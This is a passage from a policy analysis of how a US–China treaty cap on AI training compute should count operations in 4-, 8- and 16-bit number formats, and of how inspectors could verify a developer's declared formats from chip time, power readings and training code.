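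For the 8-bit developer, we assume an FP8 operation is worth 0.98 BF16 operations, the middle of the measured range. The developer's average operation is then worth 0.982 BF16 operations and has a bit-length weight of 0.55. The next table shows the number of operations allowed and, after the arrow, their worth in BF16 operations, both in units of 10^26.

| Rule | 16-bit developer | 8-bit developer | 4-bit developer |
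|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted count | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.82 |
| Bit-length weighting | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.82 → 1.79 | 3.08 → 2.52 |
| Equal-loss rates | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.02 → 1.00 | 1.22 → 1.00 |

A factor of 2.52 equals about ten months of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI cites. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. So bit-length weighting could give the 4-bit developer an advantage larger than the current American lead. The advantage depends on how much of its arithmetic the developer can do in FP4. If that share were only 75%, the weighted cap would allow training worth 1.94 × 10^26 operations.

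The measured values of r are mostly below 0.8. All results in this table are again in units of 10^26.

| Worth of an FP4 operation (r) | Measured on | Worth under the unweighted count | Worth under bit-length weighting | Operations allowed at an equal-loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | MXFP4, 8 billion parameters | 0.42 | 1.30 | 2.36 |
| 0.56 | NVFP4, same model, 2025 method | 0.60 | 1.86 | 1.66 |
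| 0.64 | NVFP4, 8 billion parameters, 2026 method | 0.68 | 2.08 | 1.48 |
| 0.74 | NVFP4, mixture of experts | 0.77 | 2.36 | 1.31 |

All of these come from runs below 10^23 operations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a much larger run, which suggests that r could be higher near the cap. The model uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4. By the standard formula, the run took 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is above MIRI's proposed cap and about a fifteenth of the cap in this example.

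To compare NVFP4 with BF16, NVIDIA took the model as it stood after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched everything to BF16, and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens. It did not train a second model entirely in BF16. On average, the NVFP4 run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. At the earlier figure of 36% more tokens per percentage point of loss, the average operation in the NVFP4 run was worth at least 0.88 BF16 operations. If 15% to 30% of the run's arithmetic was in BF16, an FP4 operation was worth about 0.85 BF16 operations.

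That estimate is probably too high. Each copy had already been trained on trillions of tokens in 4-bit, so the test can't show what a model trained in BF16 from the start would have reached. The gap was still growing on the first two copies when the test ended. On the third, it shrank almost to zero, but only because training had begun to diverge in both formats.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that after 1 trillion tokens, a smaller model trained in NVFP4 had about three times as many parameter gradients of exactly zero as the same model trained in BF16. It isn't clear whether this harms the finished model, but a small gap in loss may not capture everything that 4-bit training changes. Still, 0.8 looks like a reasonable guess for a run of this size, though the lower values in the table remain possible.

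### Chip-days needed to reach the cap

Dividing the operations in each format by the chip's speed in that format gives the seconds spent on each, and dividing their sum by 86,400 gives chip-days. Blackwell Ultra's peak speeds are 15 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 and 5 in FP8. NVIDIA gives no BF16 figure alongside these, so the BF16 speed used here is an assumed 2.5 petaFLOP/s, half the FP8 speed, which is the same ratio as on the H100.

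For 10^26 operations, the 4-bit developer's FP4 work takes (0.9 × 10^26) ÷ (15 × 10^15) = 6 × 10^9 seconds on one chip. The BF16 work takes (0.1 × 10^26) ÷ (2.5 × 10^15) = 4 × 10^9 seconds. The total is 10^10 seconds, or 116,000 chip-days. The BF16 work is a tenth of the operations but takes 40% of the time.

For Chinese hardware, Huawei's figures for its eight-chip Ascend 950DT server come to 0.425 petaFLOP/s per chip in BF16, 0.80 in HiFloat8 and 1.56 in MXFP4. The 16-bit developer would more likely have older chips, such as the 910C, so the 950DT's BF16 speed is only a stand-in for theirs.

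| Mix of formats | Blackwell Ultra | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| All BF16 | 463,000 chip-days | 2,720,000 chip-days |
| 90% in an 8-bit format | 255,000 | 1,570,000 |
| 90% in a 4-bit format | 116,000 | 940,000 |

Under an unweighted cap, the 16-bit developer needs about 24 times as many chip-days as the 4-bit developer to reach the cap. The difference in number formats accounts for a factor of 4.0, and the difference in the chips' BF16 speed accounts for the other factor of 5.9. If each developer had 100,000 chips running at 40% of their peak, the 4-bit developer would reach the cap in three days and the 16-bit developer in 68. They would spend the same amount on chips only if a day on a 950DT cost 1/24 as much as a day on a Blackwell Ultra.

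Data from actual training support the Ascend figure. BitCPM4-CANN reports a sustained 155 trillion operations per second per chip in ordinary training on the older 910B. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 7.5 million chip-days. A 950DT would match that speed at about 36% of its peak.

The advantage from 4-bit formats is much smaller in practice than on data sheets. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compares training speeds for an 8-billion-parameter model on the same type of chip. Each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second in BF16, 27,600 with NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software, and 37,900 with the fastest custom code. Four-bit training was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as BF16, which would reduce the 24-fold difference between the two developers to between about 9-fold and 12-fold.

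Some of that speed also goes to making up for lost quality. The paper's MXFP4 recipe ran 1.98 times as fast as BF16 but finished with a loss 2.11% higher, so its average operation was worth only about 0.52 of a BF16 operation. An hour of MXFP4 training therefore achieved about 1.03 times as much as an hour of BF16 training. Castro and colleagues did better on a consumer chip, where Quartet ran up to 2.6 times as fast as BF16. Each Quartet operation was worth 0.60 of a BF16 operation, so it achieved up to about 1.6 times as much training per hour.

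A Chinese developer couldn't easily close the gap by renting American chips abroad. Voice of America's Ukrainian service puts the threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule at the capacity of roughly 330 advanced NVIDIA chips. If those were ordinary Blackwell chips, they would take 456 days at peak speed to do 10^26 operations with the 4-bit developer's mix, and more than three years at 40% of peak.

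### Keeping the number and changing the rule

The counting rule sets the cap's unit, so if negotiators switched from an unweighted count to bit-length weighting and left "10^26" in the treaty, they would raise the cap for some developers and not for others. The 4-bit developer could do 3.1 times as many operations and the 8-bit developer 1.8 times as many, while the 16-bit developer would gain nothing.

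Lowering the number wouldn't restore the old cap, because each developer would need a different correction.

| Weighted cap | 16-bit developer may do | 8-bit developer may do | 4-bit developer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.00 × 10^26 | 1.82 × 10^26 | 3.08 × 10^26 |
| 5.5 × 10^25 | 0.55 × 10^26 | 1.00 × 10^26 | 1.69 × 10^26 |
| 3.25 × 10^25 | 0.33 × 10^26 | 0.59 × 10^26 | 1.00 × 10^26 |

A state could therefore accept a low headline number and win back the difference in the definitions, where few outsiders would notice.

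### Which state gains from which rule

The claims below are inferred from the arithmetic. They assume that each state wants its own developers to train as much as possible and its rival's as little as possible.

The 16-bit developer is allowed 10^26 operations under every rule, so a state with only 16-bit chips would judge the rules by what they allow its rival. It should prefer the unweighted count, accept equal-loss rates and oppose bit-length weighting. A state with 4-bit chips should rank the rules in the opposite order.

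The 4-bit state gives up less under the unweighted count than 0.82 implies, because its developers can change formats. In NVIDIA's long run, switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap to FP8. If that also worked at 10^26 operations, a developer would use 178,000 chip-days instead of 116,000 and lose almost no quality. The run would still take less than half the time of one wholly in BF16 on the same chips.

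Much of the conflict over bit-length weighting would disappear once China trained in 8 bits, which the 950DT is meant to allow. The weighted cap would give an 8-bit developer the equivalent of 1.79 × 10^26 operations, against 1.86 to 2.08 × 10^26 for a 4-bit developer at the NVFP4 values for the 8-billion-parameter model. Below r = 0.53, the 8-bit developer would have the larger allowance. Since the two states would have similar allowances, the main objection to the rule would be that it lets both train far more than the stated cap suggests.

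Once both states train in 4 bits, only differences in r would separate them, and these could favour China. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, a paper from Ant Group, reports better results from evenly spaced 4-bit numbers than from E2M1, and names Huawei's planned Ascend 960 as a promising platform for them. Imitating even spacing on E2M1 by using only its smaller values gave worse results than ordinary E2M1. If the advantage of even spacing held up, a Chinese 4-bit operation would be worth up to about 10% more than an American one. The United States would then have a reason to ask for separate rates, and China would have a reason to prefer a rule based only on bit length. But *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* found hardly any difference between HiFloat4 and NVFP4.

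Press accounts of the 2026 talks report no position from either government on how to count training operations. A technical standard or an unpublished negotiating paper might contain one. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the Shenzhen dialogue was to cover testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) also lists safety protocols on the agenda and reports that the earlier talks had produced few tangible results.

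Existing rules give only limited guidance on how a shared cap should count operations in different number formats. American export controls weight a chip's speed by bit length, while the revoked executive order on AI counted training operations without weighting them. China publishes its national computing capacity in FP16. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and that regulators can inspect these companies' training data and algorithms. He describes no duty that depends on the amount of compute.

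### Limiting the model or sharing the burden

The two states could agree on a cap of 10^26 operations and still disagree about its purpose. If the cap is meant to limit what a trained model can do, as in MIRI's draft, each operation should count in proportion to how much it improves the model. Equal-loss rates do this directly, and the unweighted count does it roughly, erring on the strict side. The hardware is irrelevant for this purpose, because a model's capability doesn't depend on whether the same training took three days or 68.

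If the cap is meant to burden both sides equally, the parties first have to define the burden. If they measure it by the chip-days needed to reach the cap, it falls mostly on the 16-bit developer. To equalize the chip-days, the treaty would have to allow the 4-bit developer 2.4 × 10^27 operations, which at r = 0.8 would give it 19 times as much training as the 16-bit developer.

The cap instead falls more heavily on the 4-bit developer if the burden is measured by how much training each side gives up. Suppose each developer would otherwise have used 100,000 chips for 100 days at 40% of their peak. The 4-bit developer would have done 3.5 × 10^27 operations, so a cap of 10^26 rules out 97% of them. The 16-bit developer would have done about 1.5 × 10^26 and loses 32%. Each government could therefore use correct arithmetic to argue that its own side bears the heavier burden.

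Bit-length weighting is a poor compromise between these two developers, although it limits chip time on a chip like the H100. The 4-bit developer would use 356,000 chip-days and the 16-bit developer 2.72 million. That cuts the ratio of chip-days from 24 to about 8, but only because the developer with the better chips trains a much stronger model. Any rule based on chip time would also need revising with each chip generation. At the 35 petaFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for training on Rubin, the FP4 part of a 10^26 run would take 30,000 chip-days instead of 69,000.

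A simpler approach would let the counting rule limit the model and settle the burden separately. Scher and colleagues suggest that one way to attract reluctant states is to offer access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the same offer could compensate a state with slower chips. China would probably ask for the faster chips themselves, since American export controls are part of the reason its developers lack them. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, which it says contradicts understandings between the two leaders. The United States has shown little interest in such a trade. The Korea Times reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that national-security export controls were "off the table" in trade talks.

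## What inspectors must know to apply each rule

Under an unweighted count, an inspector can calculate a run's total operations from the number of parameters and training tokens, whatever formats the chips used. The other two rules start from the same total but also require knowing how many operations ran in each format, which nobody can determine from a finished model.

To apply bit-length weighting, inspectors need a record of the format used in every layer and matrix product, including any change during training. If a developer follows NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe but switches to BF16 for the last 18% of the run, about 69% of the operations are in 4 bits. An inspector who missed the switch would assume 84% and multiply the total by 0.37 instead of 0.48, making the count 23% too low.

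To apply exchange rates, inspectors need the same record, plus the exact layout and scaling of each format and perhaps the training recipe. Mistakes in the record affect the count less, though. At a rate of 0.6 for NVFP4, missing the switch would make the count only 8% too low.

### Estimating the total from chip time

The European Commission lets companies estimate training compute from the model's architecture or from the hardware. The hardware-based formula is

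C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the average utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the company calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

One example in the guidelines is a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 operations.

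The number format affects the estimate through H. The 989 trillion figure is the H100's 16-bit peak, and its 8-bit peak is twice as high. Someone who used the 8-bit peak for a BF16 run, with the same assumed utilisation, would get 1.3 × 10^24 operations, twice the estimate from the 16-bit peak. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 lies between the two estimates.

Companies may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. Using the wrong peak throughput puts the estimate outside that margin, whether the peak is too high or too low. An estimate of twice the true total is off by 50% of the reported figure, and an estimate of half the true total is off by 100%.

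A run that mixes formats needs a peak somewhere in between. If 90% of the operations are in FP8 and 10% in BF16, the right value for an H100, in trillions of operations per second, is

H = 1 ÷ (0.9/1,980 + 0.1/990) = 1,800

The guidelines explain how to average over different types of chip but not over formats on one chip. For chips that run several jobs in different formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the shortest format, because it errs on the high side. This method would overstate the total for this mixed run by 10%. On Blackwell Ultra, the FP4 peak is six times the assumed BF16 peak, so the method would overstate the total by 50% for a run with 90% of its operations in FP4 and 10% in BF16 (0.9 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5).

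A developer's utilisation figure usually can't give inspectors an independent check on the operation count. Developers usually calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the chips' peak rate. If they use the same peak for H, it cancels out, so using the wrong format doesn't change the result. But the operations per token come from the parameter count, so the result is the parameter-based estimate again. An inspector who wants an independent check has to assume a utilisation. Erben and colleagues give typical values of 20% to 60%, a threefold range that is wider than the difference between BF16 and FP8.

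When operations are weighted by bit length, the inspector does not need to know which number formats a training run used. The weight cancels out the H100's extra speed in 8 bits, so the inspector can use the chip's 16-bit peak speed throughout.

| Rule | Format information needed with parameters and tokens | Format information needed with chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted count | None | Share of each format |
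| Bit-length weighting | Share of each format | None on the H100, share of each format on Blackwell Ultra |
| Exchange rates | Share and exact type of each format, perhaps the recipe | The same |

This is awkward for the unweighted count because Erben and colleagues mainly recommend that regulators use the hardware-based method. Developers may consider their model's architecture and the size of its training data trade secrets, while chip records reveal less. Developers would probably also want to protect a layer-by-layer list of formats, since it is part of the training recipe.

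### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference is not unusual. The simplicity of the parameter formula probably explains little of the difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, close to the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that includes attention.

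To resolve this, they report both estimates and take the geometric mean, which is within a factor of 1.18 of each when the two differ by a factor of 1.4. (Their annex lists the harmonic mean instead, but the results are almost the same when the estimates are that close.) Averaging gives a single number but doesn't show which estimate was more accurate.

The choice of counting rule can matter more than the choice of method. The unweighted count is four times the bit-length-weighted count for a run entirely in FP4, and 2.7 times for NVIDIA's 4-bit mix. For FP8 it is at most twice the weighted count, which is about the size of a fairly ordinary disagreement between the methods. However, a treaty can settle the choice of rule in one sentence, whereas measurement error remains under any rule.

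Comparing the methods can also test a declared format. Suppose a run took 10^24 operations by the parameter formula, and the records show 200,000 H100-hours. At the 16-bit peak, the chips could have done only 7.1 × 10^23 operations in that time, so at least part of the run must have used a shorter format. If the records show 500,000 hours, the implied utilisation is 56% in BF16 or 28% in FP8. Both are normal, so an inspector can't tell from the hours which format the developer used. Chip records are therefore better at ruling out a long format than a short one, but an inspector checking a claimed discount needs to know whether the developer used the short one.

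Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the estimates as evidence that a company had broken the rules. That margin may suit a threshold meant to pick out the largest models, but it is much too loose for checking formats, because even on Blackwell Ultra the FP4 peak is only about six times the assumed BF16 peak. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing a company's own figures with one another can't reliably expose fraud.

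The finished model also provides some evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest inferring a model's training compute from its test performance. This would count a 4-bit operation at roughly its worth, since a model trained in NVFP4 performs like one trained with fewer BF16 operations. But if an NVFP4 operation is worth 0.6 BF16 operations, the difference equals only about five months of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate, so an inspector could easily mistake a better algorithm for a format with more bits.

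### Estimating operations from power

A 2026 experiment tested whether someone with no access to the training code could estimate the number of operations. It used a machine with two V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. The estimate relied on three signals: the power each chip drew, how much of the time its memory was active, and the traffic between the two chips. For comparison, separate software calculated the true total from the sizes of the matrices in each multiplication.

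The experimenter ran a small language-model training script in 88 configurations, ten times each, on random tokens. The experimenter then calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1% with all three signals in a simple linear formula, and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network reduced it to 10.4%.

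These errors are well within the Commission's 30% margin. The result for power alone is encouraging because inspectors could install external power meters, although this experiment used readings from the chips' own sensors. The estimator was less reliable when the experimenter designed runs to mislead it. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The experiment also used only two old chips training on random tokens, so its results may not hold for a cluster of thousands.

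The experiment didn't show whether power readings can identify the number format, because every run used FP16, the shortest floating-point format available on the V100. The linear version of the estimator subtracts the power the chips use for other purposes and divides the remaining energy by a fixed amount per operation, and that amount would be wrong for another format.

An inspector who estimates operations from power readings, using a method calibrated on FP16, would count 10^24 FP8 operations as roughly 4.9 × 10^23 and 10^24 FP4 operations as roughly 3.6 × 10^23. These estimates use the energy figures given earlier for exchange rates, with a 16-bit running total, and leave out the energy for moving data, which would change both. An inspector who doesn't know the format therefore gets something close to a weighted count from a power meter. To turn it into an unweighted count, the inspector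 has to find out the format some other way.

### Confirming what a developer declares

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how inspectors could check whole data centers. Developers would confidentially declare their training runs, and inspectors would check that each declaration is accurate and that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did.

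For the second check, they suggest estimating the operations from measured power:

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P is the power and e is the number of operations per unit of energy. Their product is added up over the period. The difficult term is e, because it depends on the bit length, the numbers being multiplied, the movement of data, the clock speed and the temperature. Even the weather has an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

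Inspectors might therefore end up with what Baker and colleagues call a "menu of options", with one total if the chips were training a model and another if they were running one. The developer would have to show results that match one of the options. Different number formats would add more options. By the same energy figures, the electricity for 10^24 FP16 operations could power about 2 × 10^24 FP8 operations. These two options count almost the same under bit-length weighting but differ by about a factor of two under an unweighted count.

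If inspectors can't tell which option is right, they can assume the one that gives the highest operation count. This catches more violations but, as Baker and colleagues warn, can also implicate honest developers. On Blackwell Ultra, an inspector who always assumed FP4 would expect a developer that trained in BF16 to account for about six times as many operations as it had performed.

Declarations are a better way to establish the format. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, they would include the training code and data, and the code normally specifies each calculation's format. Inspectors could count the operations by analysing the code, or by rerunning parts of it with software that records what the chips do. They could do this on a secure cluster that releases only a small amount of information, such as whether the run complied.

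Inspectors could verify that the declared code produced the model by repeating random segments of training on trusted chips and checking whether the results approximately match. Baker and colleagues don't apply this test to number formats, but in principle it should work for formats too, because rounding to FP4 changes the parameters differently from rounding to BF16. The developer would have to save the random choices used in stochastic rounding so that inspectors could repeat them. The test would also have to be precise enough to distinguish a change of format from the small differences that arise from repeating training on other machines.

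Chips could also sign records of their own work. These records would give inspectors the most detailed view, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips are strong enough. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and could start sooner. They may work well here, since many engineers on a large project would know which number formats it used.

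Much of the technology that Baker and colleagues describe doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. They designed their scheme for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times MIRI's cap, so the methods would fit a cap of 10^26 better. At 10^24, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller clusters, where Baker and colleagues expect verification to be more intrusive and to require more precise methods.

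### The incentive to misreport

Any discount for short formats gives developers a reason to overstate how much of their training used those formats. Under an unweighted count based on parameters and tokens, overstating this would gain them nothing. If inspectors relied on chip time instead, developers would have a reason to overstate their use of longer formats, because chips have lower peak rates in those formats and the calculated total would be smaller.

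A developer gains more from a false claim when the discount is larger. The table shows the most a developer could gain by falsely reporting a run done entirely in BF16 as one done entirely in FP4.

| Weight of an FP4 operation | Operations possible under a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted count) | 1.00 × 10^24 |
| 0.8 (cautious exchange rate) | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 0.6 (approximate equal-loss rate for NVFP4) | 1.67 × 10^24 |
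| 0.25 (bit-length weighting) | 4.00 × 10^24 |

A fourfold gain would justify expensive checks, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing it. But the cautious rate of 0.8 lowers the count by at most 20%, which is less than the 30% error the Commission accepts. Inspectors working to that margin couldn't tell from the total whether a developer had qualified for the reduction.
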